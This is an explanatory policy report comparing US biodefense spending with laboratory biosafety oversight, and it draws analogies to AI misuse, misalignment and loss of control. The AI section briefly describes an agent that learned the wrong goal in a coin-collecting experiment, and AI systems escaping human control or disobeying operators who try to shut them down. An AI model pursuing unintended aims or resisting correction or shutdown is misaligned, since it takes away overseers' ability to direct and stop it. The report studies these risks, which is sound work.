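# Bioterrorism defense, laboratory accident oversight and what they suggest about AI risk priorities

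## Biological attack, laboratory accident and what is being compared

An outbreak can start deliberately, when someone releases a pathogen as a weapon, or accidentally, when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory that studies it. The United States has treated these two dangers very differently. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn, it spent tens of billions of dollars on defense against biological attack. But in May 2025 it still had no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The country's main manual of safe laboratory practice is only advisory.

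One possible explanation is that governments take threats from enemies more seriously than accidents in research they fund. If that is right, the same habit might shape policy on artificial intelligence, where hostile users and the developers' own systems both pose dangers. Whether it is right depends on exactly what one compares, so the terms need to be defined first.

### The terms

Biodefense is preparation for and response to deliberate biological attack, including drugs, vaccines, detection and research. Biosafety is the set of practices and containment measures that prevent unintentional exposure to a biological agent or its unintentional release. Biosecurity is the control of agents and information to prevent theft, misuse and intentional release. Biosafety is the older idea, and it grew out of scientists' efforts to stop infections in their laboratories. Health officials told the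 Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, that "biosecurity" took on its present meaning only in the late 1990s (GAO, *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, 2026).

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) jointly publish an advisory manual that sorts laboratory work into four biosafety levels. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

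| Level | Agents | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Lab coat, gloves and eye protection; work on an open bench |
| 2 | Moderate-risk agents that may cause disease if someone inhales, swallows or touches them | A safety cabinet for any step that could splash or spray |
| 3 | Agents that may spread through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | All work inside a safety cabinet; respirators where necessary |
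| 4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne spread and life-threatening disease, without vaccine or treatment | An airtight laboratory with filtered exhaust; often full-body suits |

A high-containment laboratory operates at biosafety level 3 or 4. The institution doing the work chooses the level after it and the lead scientist assess the organism and the planned experiments.

Binding law also covers some pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, including the Ebola and smallpox viruses. Anyone in the United States who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. In 2022, 187 registered entities had level 3 laboratories and 8 had level 4 laboratories (Congressional Research Service, *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, 2024).

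Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties. Much of it is uncontroversial, but experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat are disputed because the resulting pathogen could escape and the published method could help an attacker. "Dangerous gain-of-function research" is a legal category within this field. An executive order defined it in May 2025, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) redefined it in July 2026 as work that federal money may not support.

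### One cold room, two dangers

The same stored pathogen could be used in an attack or released by accident. On July 1, 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist clearing out a cold storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move found twelve boxes that were not his. They held 327 glass vials, six of them labeled as variola, the smallpox virus. Smallpox had been declared eradicated in 1980, and the World Health Organization had recommended that only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, keep any stocks. The FDA (2016) later dated the vials to between about 1946 and 1964, but nobody could say who had made them or how they got into the room.

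A thief could have taken one of the smallpox vials found at NIH without any record showing the loss. Since 1992, FDA laboratories had shared the room where the vials were found, and no single person was responsible for everything in it. The agency had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories after smallpox was eradicated, or in 2003, when the Federal Select Agent Program began. *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* (Reardon, 2014) reports that the discovery made Inger Damon, the head of smallpox research at the CDC, worry that other undisclosed stocks might exist elsewhere.

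The boxes could have caused an accident without anyone stealing them. Two FDA scientists looked through them on the spot, and that evening a manager helped pack them into a larger carton and carried it by hand, alone, to another building, which broke the CDC's guidelines for packaging and moving select agents. The vials labeled as infectious were intact, and the FDA had no evidence that anyone had been exposed, according to its statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014). Investigators did find one damaged vial, which apparently contained normal spleen tissue. But a single case of smallpox anywhere would be a public health emergency, as Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* pointed out.

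Both dangers arose from the lack of an inventory and an owner, so the same fixes addressed both. The FDA now requires every storage unit that holds hazardous agents to have a named person responsible for it and a current electronic inventory of its contents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, observes that tracking materials and controlling who may handle them mainly prevents diversion but also lowers the risk of accidents.

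The NIH officer who took custody of the boxes began telephoning the FBI about half an hour after first hearing of them, and then notified the CDC. The two agencies investigated jointly. The CDC's letter on that investigation, part of NIH's *Draft Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel Supplement to Appendices E F*, invokes the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. A statute that Congress had passed with terrorists in mind therefore covered a case of forgotten storage. This could mean that American law is applied to pathogens mainly when officials suspect an enemy, or equally that a law against attack is also useful for safety.

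### AI misuse, misaligned AI and loss of control

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or planning a biological attack. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, which can happen without malice on anyone's part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had been rewarded for collecting the coin but had learned to go to that location.

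Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term has no settled definition, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out, although California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both use it. The European wording, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. A model that disobeyed its operators for an hour before they cut its power would arguably meet the European definition but not the stricter one.

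Misalignment and loss of control are also separate. A misaligned system may be weak and easy to switch off. A system may also escape control because someone told it to, a possibility Bengio and colleagues raise, and that event would be both misuse and loss of control.

AI misuse resembles a biological attack, since a hostile person turns a technology against others. Misaligned AI resembles a laboratory accident, since the harm comes from the developer's own work without anyone intending it, and a government would have to restrain people whose work it may fund or want to succeed. AI companies have borrowed from biology directly. In the first version of its safety policy, since rewritten, Anthropic (2023) divided catastrophic risk into deliberate misuse and models that act against their designers' intent, and graded its precautions in "AI Safety Levels" loosely modeled on the biosafety levels.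 David Manheim (2024) argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that comparison can help as an analytic tool, but that the differences are more compelling than the similarities.

### The preference claim

The suspicion about governments is that, for comparable expected harm, they spend more and regulate more to guard against adversaries than to guard against accidents from research they conduct, fund or favor. Expected harm is the probability of each possible event multiplied by its severity, added up across all the events.

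Two qualifications in the claim matter most. Without "for comparable expected harm", any state that feared a large attack and a small accident would confirm the claim just by acting sensibly. The accidents must also come from research in which the state has a stake, because a government that neglects accidents everywhere, including in industries it cares nothing about, is careless rather than partial to its own projects.

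Insiders fit neither category neatly. A scientist who steals from his own laboratory counts here as an adversary because he intends harm, but the precautions against him burden laboratories that the state favors. American laboratories have had programs to vet insiders since 2001. GAO's 2009 report *High-Containment Laboratories* found that nobody had evaluated what these programs cost or whether they worked.

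A state can "spend and regulate more" against adversaries than against accidents in at least three ways, and it may do some and not others. It may put more money into defense against adversaries. It may write stricter laws against them, with wider coverage, real inspections and penalties. Or it may respond faster, moving from warning to binding action in months when an accident of similar seriousness would lead to years of study.

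The American rules give the claim some initial support on strictness of law. The Congressional Research Service's 2024 survey of the main oversight measures lists the advisory manual and a set of NIH guidelines under biosafety alone. The guidelines bind only institutions with NIH funding for the relevant work. The survey lists the Select Agent Program, which carries legal penalties regardless of who funds the research, under both biosecurity and biosafety. The program with penalties is therefore the one that guards against theft, but the support is modest because it also makes laboratories safer.

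GAO called for a national strategy on high-containment laboratories in September 2009, and in July 2014 it still found no federal entity responsible for one, as Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported. The delay of nearly five years looks long, but it supports the preference claim only if equally serious and well-founded warnings of attack got a quicker response.

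### Why unequal spending proves nothing by itself

The difference in spending is the most striking part of the contrast between how the United States treats biological attack and laboratory accident, but on its own it is the weakest evidence. Attack may be the larger danger, and even if the two dangers are equal, one may cost more to reduce than the other.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks and accidents would each cause an average of 100 deaths a year. A vaccine stockpile would prevent 40 of the deaths from attacks and cost the state $1 billion. An inspection service would prevent 60 of the deaths from accidents and cost the state only $10 million, because the laboratories pay for the ventilation, training and staff time that inspectors require. A government that buys both spends a hundred times as much on attacks as on accidents, but it has not neglected either risk, and it prevents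 more deaths from accidents than from attacks.

An impartial government divides its spending so that the last dollar spent on each danger prevents the same amount of harm. Let *H*<sub>A</sub>(*s*) be the expected harm from attack when the state spends *s* against it, and *H*<sub>B</sub>(*s*) the same quantity for accidents. If extra spending brings diminishing returns, a fixed budget does the most good where *H*<sub>A</sub>′(*s*<sub>A</sub>) = *H*<sub>B</sub>′(*s*<sub>B</sub>). The totals *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> can still be very different. The state would reveal a preference if it kept a dollar in defense against attack when that dollar would prevent more harm in laboratory safety.

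The tools differ as well. A stockpile needs factories and purchases every few years, while a safety rule may need little more than a signature and some inspectors. The penalties for breaking a rule can still be severe. Under the July 2026 policy, a researcher who breaks the terms may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. This penalty costs the treasury almost nothing, so appropriations don't reflect the concern behind it.

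Spending also can't be divided cleanly between attack and accident. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis 2024) follows each step by step and marks where each safeguard applies. Intelligence work against would-be attackers helps only with attacks. Disease surveillance, diagnostics and drugs help whatever started the outbreak, so some of what a budget labels biodefense also protects people from laboratory accidents. Surveillance may also deter attackers who expect to be detected, a benefit that doesn't apply to accidents. But biodefense research needs laboratories, and accidents can happen in any laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. High-containment laboratories had multiplied by the time GAO testified to Congress about them in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), so some biodefense spending may have increased the risk of accidents.

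### Evidence for and against the claim

The best evidence for the preference claim would come from cases that pose similar danger but differ in whether an enemy is involved. If a state requires an inventory when it fears theft but leaves the same inventory optional when it fears a spill, with similar harm at stake, expected harm cannot explain the difference. Evidence that officials exempted their own laboratories from safety rules they imposed on private ones would also support the claim, as would finding the same pattern in several countries and in technologies other than biology.

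A credible estimate that attack threatened far more harm than accident would count against this claim, as would evidence that more money for laboratory safety would have achieved little. States that police their own research strictly would also count against it, even if they spend little on enforcement.

Batalis finds that American oversight is tougher for federally funded research than for private laboratories, the opposite of what we would expect if the state shielded the research it pays for. Apart from the Select Agent Program, the federal mechanisms apply mainly to research with federal funding. The July 2026 ban also leaves privately funded work for later action. A condition on a grant is easier to impose than a new law, which could explain the difference. But since federal research does have rules, the claim that the state shields it would have to rest on how demanding those rules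 are and whether anyone enforces them against the agencies' own laboratories.

Large biological attacks and large laboratory outbreaks are both rare, so estimates of their expected harm will stay rough. This is the biggest problem for comparisons of spending, which require estimates of both dangers and of what each dollar buys. Comparing the legal duties on a single laboratory, or the months between a warning and a rule, depends less on these estimates but still requires cases with roughly similar stakes.

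## What the United States spent on defense against biological attack

### The anthrax letters

Heavy American spending on biodefense followed the anthrax attacks of September and October 2001, when someone mailed spores to news organizations in New York and Florida and to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people fell ill. Half had the skin form, which antibiotics usually cure, and half had inhaled the spores, which is far more dangerous. Five of the second group died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Mail-sorting machines had forced spores out of sealed envelopes, but investigators never established how the hospital employee and the Connecticut woman came into contact with them.

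Many people first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq, but the FBI came to suspect someone in the United States. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American laboratories used in vaccine research. For years the investigation focused publicly on Steven Hatfill, a former Army laboratory scientist, whom the government cleared in 2008 after agreeing to a settlement worth $5.8 million. By then the FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone, but no court ever tested the evidence.

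The scientific evidence in the case relied on small genetic differences. When technicians grew spores from the letters, a few colonies looked unusual, and geneticists traced their appearance to mutations. The FBI then looked for four of these mutations in about a thousand samples of the Ames strain collected from laboratories. Only eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced them all to one flask of spores that Ivins was responsible for.

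A committee of the National Academies reviewed this work at the FBI's request and in 2011 judged it weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The spores in the letters were consistent with an origin in the flask, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and someone must have regrown the spores at least once before mailing them. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the FBI's other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours alone in the laboratory, so its report doesn't settle whether he was guilty.

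If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the government's biodefense program. But Congress and the White House set up most of the new programs between 2001 and 2004, years before the FBI settled on Ivins, to prepare for a larger attack by foreign terrorists.

### What the money bought

Thirteen years after the attacks, the federal biodefense budget was nearly eleven times its size at the time of the letters, according to *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* weapons by non-state groups. Sell and Watson, in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, set out the civilian spending program by program. Six programs account for about $43 billion of the $72 billion they list for fiscal years 2001 to 2013. (The federal fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.)

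| Program | Funding, FY2001–2013 | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| NIH research on biodefense and emerging diseases | $15.9 billion | Study of dangerous pathogens; early work on drugs, vaccines and tests |
| CDC grants to states and cities | $9.6 billion | Planning and response capacity in local health departments |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $6.5 billion | Reserves of drugs, vaccines and supplies |
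| Project BioShield | $5.6 billion | A guaranteed market for new drugs and vaccines |
| Hospital preparedness grants | $5.0 billion | Capacity to treat a surge of patients |
| BioWatch | $0.7 billion, counted from FY2007 | Air samplers in large cities |

The research, drug development and stockpile programs work in sequence. NIH pays for basic science and early trials. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) then takes promising candidates through late-stage trials and manufacturing. After the FDA approves a product, the government may buy it for the stockpile. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's emergency agency, runs both BARDA and the stockpile. By March 2026, BARDA's investments had led to 110 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise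 Multiyear Budget* (2026).

Companies had little reason to develop a smallpox vaccine because only governments buy one in an ordinary year. To create demand, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for purchases over ten years under Project BioShield. *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* explains that before the health department can draw on the fund, the Department of Homeland Security must determine that an agent poses a "material threat" to the population sufficient to affect national security.

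By 2013 the fund had committed $505 million to 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine, $433 million to a smallpox antiviral, $415 million to botulism antitoxin and about $690 million to nearly 29 million doses of an existing anthrax vaccine. The largest contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, failed, and the government cancelled the $879 million order and recovered all but $2 million. Sell and Watson also record transfers of about $2 billion out of the fund, mostly to BARDA, with smaller sums for NIH research and pandemic influenza.

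*The pharmaceuticalisation of security* acknowledges that BioShield's success is still debated, although the program had by then added eleven products to the stockpile. Nobody can run the decisive test for several of these products. For example, researchers can't ethically infect people with anthrax, so the FDA approved raxibacumab, an antibody against the anthrax toxin, based on animal experiments. The smallpox vaccine did prove useful in a natural outbreak, when it became the main American vaccine against mpox in 2022.

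The stockpile has had trouble keeping the products that BioShield developed. Vaccines and drugs expire, and every new product adds a permanent cost of storage and replacement. ASPR reports that the stockpile's budget has not kept pace, and warns that products without commercial buyers may disappear and the government may lose its investment in them. The stockpile received $980 million in fiscal year 2025, and the president requested $750 million for 2026. The agencies estimate that it will need about $2.1 billion for 2027. Agencies have an interest in a high estimate, and this one does not account for competing priorities, but the stockpile does have to replace products that expire.

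BioWatch has the weakest record of the six programs. Samplers in large cities draw air through filters, and workers take the filters to a laboratory to test for the genetic material of a few dangerous agents, so a warning comes many hours after a release. GAO concluded in 2015 that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information on whether the system could detect an attack. A faster version, "Generation 3", was supposed to replace it. *Biosurveillance*, a review of detection systems, recommended testing that version in the field before expanding the network, but the president's 2014 budget requested no money for Generation 3. In *The State of U.S. Biodefense* (2025), Asha George, who directs the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials, complained about BioWatch's 22-year-old technology. Her commission wants the government to replace the system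 or close it.

The grants to states and hospitals are the spending least specific to biological attack, since a health department that can hand out antibiotics after an anthrax release can also run clinics in a flu pandemic. They were also the first to shrink, and the 2014 request was 30 percent below the 2002 level for state and local grants and 46 percent below the 2006 level for hospital grants. George supports the aim of the hospital program but says it has struggled since it began.

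No one seems to have measured what this spending achieved. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) found no quantitative assessment of how much federal health security spending had reduced the chance of bioterrorism, biological warfare or natural pandemics. There has not been another attack on the scale of the letters, but that is weak evidence that the spending worked, because such attacks were also rare before it.

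### How the total depends on the definition

The $72 billion comes from a series of annual articles, originally titled "Billions for Biodefense", by analysts at a research center in Baltimore. They read agency budgets and telephoned officials for figures the documents left out. The main total includes every civilian program with a significant biodefense goal, and counts each in full even if most of its work concerns something else. It leaves out general disaster programs that don't mention biodefense, funding solely for pandemic influenza, and military programs with no civilian use. A narrower total covers programs that deal entirely with deliberate attacks on civilians. A hospital grant that helps prepare for both hurricanes and anthrax counts in full toward the main total but not toward the narrower one, so the true cost of defending against attack lies between them.

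The edition published in 2012 gave a main total of $71.83 billion for fiscal years 2001 to 2013, of which $11.87 billion, or 17 percent, went to programs solely for biodefense. For 2013 alone, the share was 10 percent, or $574 million out of $5.54 billion, according to the abstract on the Virtual Biosecurity Center's website. A year later, the tables in Sell and Watson imply $72.13 billion and $13.06 billion for the same thirteen years. The main total changed little, but the total for programs solely for biodefense grew by more than a billion dollars, probably because the analysts had sorted some programs differently.

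Even the narrower total includes money for purposes other than defense against attack. BioShield, which makes up over 40 percent of it, also bought treatments for radiation exposure. The total also includes $550 million for a Defense Department program whose title mentions biosecurity and biosafety along with the detection of threat agents. That program was part of an effort to secure pathogens and support laboratories abroad, so the analysts were counting U.S. spending on laboratory safety in other countries as defense against attack. The only separate line in the narrower total for overseeing laboratories at home is $9 million for the Agriculture Department's work on select agents. The CDC's part of the select agent program is included in a larger preparedness budget.

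Other analysts used a broader definition of biodefense spending. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, included more military spending and $1.3 billion for the Postal Service. Its *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008) gives a figure that can be compared with the Baltimore series for the same nine years.

| What the total includes | FY2001–2009 | Source |
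|---|---|---|
| Programs solely for civilian biodefense | $11.1 billion | Sell and Watson |
| All civilian programs with a significant biodefense goal | $49.3 billion | Sell and Watson |
| A wider set, with more military programs and the Postal Service | $57.0 billion | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation |

The largest figure is five times the smallest, so "tens of billions" is a fair description of American biodefense spending, though most of the money also served other purposes. The $72 billion figure overstates the cost of protection against terrorists several times over.

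The Baltimore analysts later widened their subject to "health security", which includes nuclear, chemical and natural threats. In *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, Watson and Watson (2017) estimated total funding of about $12.9 billion for fiscal year 2017, with around 13 percent for biosecurity programs against bioterrorism. But the 2017 edition of the series defined its biosecurity category to include accidental releases from laboratories as well as deliberate ones, so readers can't separate spending on attacks from spending on accidents.

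Little of the money went to preventing attacks. FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* cites an earlier count by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which found that only 2 percent of more than $36 billion had gone to preventing other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. By the Center's figures, prevention funding more than doubled between 2007 and the 2009 request. In 2023 the share was again about 2 percent ($264 million of $11.27 billion), according to the table in the *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) from the White House budget office, OMB. The report's summary gives 6 percent, which the table doesn't support. The categories differ, since OMB counted prevention of biological incidents generally. Still, the low share complicates the idea that the government was preoccupied with its enemies,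 since most of the money prepared the country to treat sick people whatever the cause of their illness.

That OMB report also contains the latest official total for the whole government. It puts biodefense at $12.06 billion in fiscal year 2022 and the request for 2023 at $11.27 billion, excluding emergency money for COVID-19 and a separate request for $88.2 billion over five years. OMB does not appear to have published a later edition, although the law asks for one every year. For 2024 to 2026 there are only partial official figures and one much larger outside estimate:

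- ASPR had a budget of $3.63 billion in 2024 and requested $3.77 billion for 2025, according to ASPR's *FY 2025 President's Request*.
- The health department as a whole received $6.7 billion in 2025 for drugs, vaccines and related work against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, and the president requested the same for 2026, as ASPR's multiyear budget reports.
- A working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put existing biodefense funding at $30.3 billion and said that the 2026 request would cut it by $3.4 billion. Its report is Friedrichs (2026), in *American Biodefense*.

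The working group's figure is two and a half times OMB's figure for 2022. Growth in spending can hardly explain a gap that large, so the two figures almost certainly include different programs and can't be used to tell whether biodefense spending rose or fell in between.

Funding has looked likely to fall since 2025, at least judging by the White House's requests. Friedrichs reports proposed cuts of 35 percent for BARDA and 40 percent for NIH. Managers told NIH staff to remove the word "biodefense" from the agency's website, according to a report in Nature relayed by Infection Control Today (2026). Federal health agencies want much more money. For 2027 to 2029 they propose $53.5 billion for medical countermeasures, against $20 billion if funding stays flat, as CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports. About 65 percent of their five-year estimate is for emerging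 diseases and for technologies that work against many threats, and pandemic influenza is the largest single item. The 2026 plans respond mostly to the risk of another pandemic, rather than to the fear of terrorism that drove spending in 2002.

### Many departments and no single budget

The United States funded biodefense, but nobody managed it as a whole. George counts responsibilities in all 15 Cabinet departments, nine independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution, and says biological defense is not a top priority for any of them. Each department negotiates its own budget with OMB. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) objected that the phrase "biodefense enterprise" suggests coordination that does not exist. The commission was still asking for a unified budget six years later, according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup*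 (2024).

For most of this period the government did not know how much it was spending. In 2017 Watson and Watson found that neither OMB nor Congress officially tracked health security programs as a whole, so the best totals came from analysts in Baltimore. Congress then ordered OMB to add up the biodefense programs. In the resulting report, OMB could not assign $2.9 billion, about a quarter of the request, to any category of work, and it conceded that its categories were dated and overlapping.

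Disease surveillance has the same trouble. Several departments collect data on people, animals, crops and soldiers but combine it poorly. Friedrichs notes that some public health data is still sent by fax. Every administration since 1996 has published a plan against biological threats, but Congress has never fully funded one and no administration has fully carried one out. Tradeline's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center Awarded Full Funding* (2017) reports that Homeland Security planned to close the center, at Fort Detrick, in 2017 until the House of Representatives restored its $60 million budget.

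This disorder weakens one argument for the preference claim. Friedrichs complains that no single federal body oversees laboratories, but nobody has been in charge of biodefense either, despite its budget. Laboratory oversight may therefore be fragmented because the federal government handles any subject that crosses many departments this way, rather than because it is especially lenient toward research.

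### More laboratories and more people

Some of the money went to building laboratories where accidents could happen. NIH spent $899 million on bioterrorism research facilities at universities and other outside institutions, nearly all of it by fiscal year 2005. This paid for two national laboratories with biosafety level 4 space, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas, and about a dozen regional laboratories at level 3. Homeland Security spent another $188 million to build its center at Fort Detrick. Together, this construction was about 1.5 percent of the $72 billion. It affected risk more than that share suggests, because the buildings last for decades and NIH's research grants, at $1.3 billion or more a year, paid for the scientists and pathogens to fill them.

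GAO told Congress in 2007 that the country had five level 4 laboratories before the 2001 attacks and fifteen by then, including at least one still in planning. No comparable count of level 3 laboratories exists, because no agency was responsible for keeping one. The number of people handling select agents before 2002 is also uncertain, because federal law tracked transfers of the agents between laboratories but not their possession. By 2008 a commission that Congress had created to study weapons of mass destruction counted about 400 facilities and nearly 15,000 people with permission to handle select agents. The number of facilities later fell to 291 registered laboratories in 2015, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense Indicators*.

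This growth raises the risk from insiders as well as the risk of accidents, because more people could do what the FBI believes Ivins did. If each person with access has the same small chance of committing theft or sabotage, tripling their number roughly triples the chance of such an event. Better vetting could offset the increase, and new buildings may well be safer than the ones they replaced.

In 2015 the registered laboratories reported 233 potential exposures of workers or releases beyond the primary containment barriers, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The category is broad, and most such reports do not involve an infection. Nobody can compare this figure with those from the years before the anthrax letters, because laboratories then had no general duty to report such events to the federal government.

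## Who oversees laboratory safety in the United States

The rules an American laboratory must follow to prevent accidents depend mostly on which organism it keeps and who pays for the work. In 2024, a company that kept the bacterium *Ralstonia solanacearum*, which makes plants wilt, had to register with the federal government and submit its staff to FBI checks because the bacterium was on the list of select agents. The same company could keep a hantavirus, which kills more than a third of the people who develop its lung disease, without registering because that virus was not on the list.

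Several agencies set overlapping rules for laboratory safety, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* points out. These rules form five layers.

| Layer | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Anyone in the country | Possession, use or transfer of a listed agent | Federal inspectors | Suspension, fines, prison |
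| NIH Guidelines | Institutions with NIH money for genetic engineering research | Work with engineered genetic material | The institution's own biosafety committee; NIH | Loss of funding |
| CDC/NIH biosafety manual | Nobody directly | Work with any infectious agent | The institution | None |
| Workplace safety law | Private employers; public ones only in part | A serious hazard to employees | Federal or state labor inspectors | Fines |
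| Other grant conditions | Whoever accepts the grant | Acceptance of the money | The funding agency | Loss of funding |

### How the Federal Select Agent Program works

Congress first regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens in an antiterrorism law of 1996, and in 2002 it extended control to possession and use. The Federal Select Agent Program describes the resulting process in its annual report for 2024:

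1. The laboratory applies for registration. It lists the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the planned work and the rooms. The CDC handles agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture handles those that threaten animals or plants. For an agent that threatens both people and animals, the laboratory may choose.
2. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records on everyone who will have access. Serious criminal convictions, illegal drug use and unlawful immigration status are among the grounds for refusal. An approval lasts three years.
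3. Inspectors visit before the agencies issue a certificate, and usually again every three years when the registration comes up for renewal. They may also arrive unannounced.
4. The laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release. "Release" covers a worker's exposure as well as an escape past the primary barriers, so a needlestick counts.
5. A laboratory with serious faults must fix them within 30 days or agree to a corrective plan with deadlines. If a fault endangers health, the agencies can suspend the registration.

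A suspension can apply to one agent, one lead scientist or one area rather than the whole laboratory, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. For more serious or repeated failures, the agencies can revoke the registration, refer the case for fines or notify the FBI. Anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without registration faces up to five years in prison. The 2002 statute set fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, and inflation adjustments have since raised them.

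The program must approve a few kinds of experiment in advance, such as those that make a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors might need against it. In 2024 it received two requests for approval, both for work on botulinum toxin, and granted them. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), an assessment of the program for an AI policy institute, reports that the program had stopped about ten such experiments by late 2021.

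### What the program recorded in 2024

At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered and 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents. The program carried out 196 inspections that year. The FBI check ruled out 18 people: seven for their immigration status, six for convictions, three for drug use, one because of a mental health ruling and one because of a pending indictment. None was ruled out for a link to terrorism. A records check would miss a scientist who has no record and later turns hostile.

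Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One laboratory recovered what it had lost, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. The program told the FBI about 14 security matters, including the losses, a suspicious email, and a trespasser who never reached the registered rooms.

Accidents were far more common. The program received 273 reports of releases, 231 of which exposed a worker. But 190 of the reports came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample. Staff there may handle a sample on an open bench before anyone knows what is in it. Registered laboratories made the other 83 reports, so citing all 273 releases as their failures overstates the number more than threefold. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment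 after the releases, 876 worked at unregistered institutions.

According to the program, none of the releases caused an illness or spread disease beyond the laboratory. It also reports that since 2003 work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no reported illness among the public. That is a good record, but it relies on laboratories to report their own accidents, and two decades without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of one that might happen once in a century.

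In 2024 the program suspended or revoked no registrations, and it referred one institution for a possible fine over its inventory and records. Anderson-Samways and Acharya count about ten suspensions or revocations by 2016, when about 300 institutions held registrations. They take this as evidence that the program catches risky behavior. A year without suspensions is harder to interpret, because either careful laboratories or lenient inspectors could explain it.

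The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run select agent laboratories themselves, which gives some reason to worry that their oversight is lenient. According to Zimmer, in *Report Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*, GAO found in 2017 that oversight lacked independence, among other flaws. Five of the eight registered institutions with level 4 laboratories, the highest level of containment, are federal bodies, so the government is mostly inspecting itself at that level.

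### Laws against terrorists that also prevent accidents

The program's legal basis is two bioterrorism statutes from 2002, and the FBI excludes people on grounds set out in the USA PATRIOT Act. But the regulations under these laws also contain many ordinary safety requirements. Each laboratory needs separate plans for protecting staff from infection, preventing theft and responding to incidents. Anderson-Samways and Acharya add that inspectors use checklists drawn from the CDC/NIH manual. As a result, the manual is close to binding for select agents, though it is advisory everywhere else.

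The program's strictest rules are still based on the risk of attack. A 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required the agencies to put the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse into a top tier, Tier 1. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions had a Tier 1 agent. The tier included anthrax, smallpox, Ebola, plague and botulinum toxin, but not the SARS virus or the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, which are ordinary select agents.

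A ranking by the danger of accidents would look different. Botulinum toxin is extremely poisonous, but it can't spread from one person to another, so a spill would threaten only the people near it. The 1918 virus killed tens of millions of people, and an infected worker could carry it home, though it might do less damage now because many people have some immunity to related strains. The tiers also affect safety rules, since the regulations require an occupational health program for staff with access to Tier 1 agents but not for staff who work only with other select agents.

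This supports the preference claim better than the difference in spending does, because it comes from a single set of rules that the same agencies enforce. The officials who wrote those rules asked which agents an attacker would want, but they don't seem to have made a comparable top tier for the agents most likely to start an epidemic by accident. Still, the 1918 virus is a select agent, so any laboratory that holds it must meet all the program's basic safety requirements.

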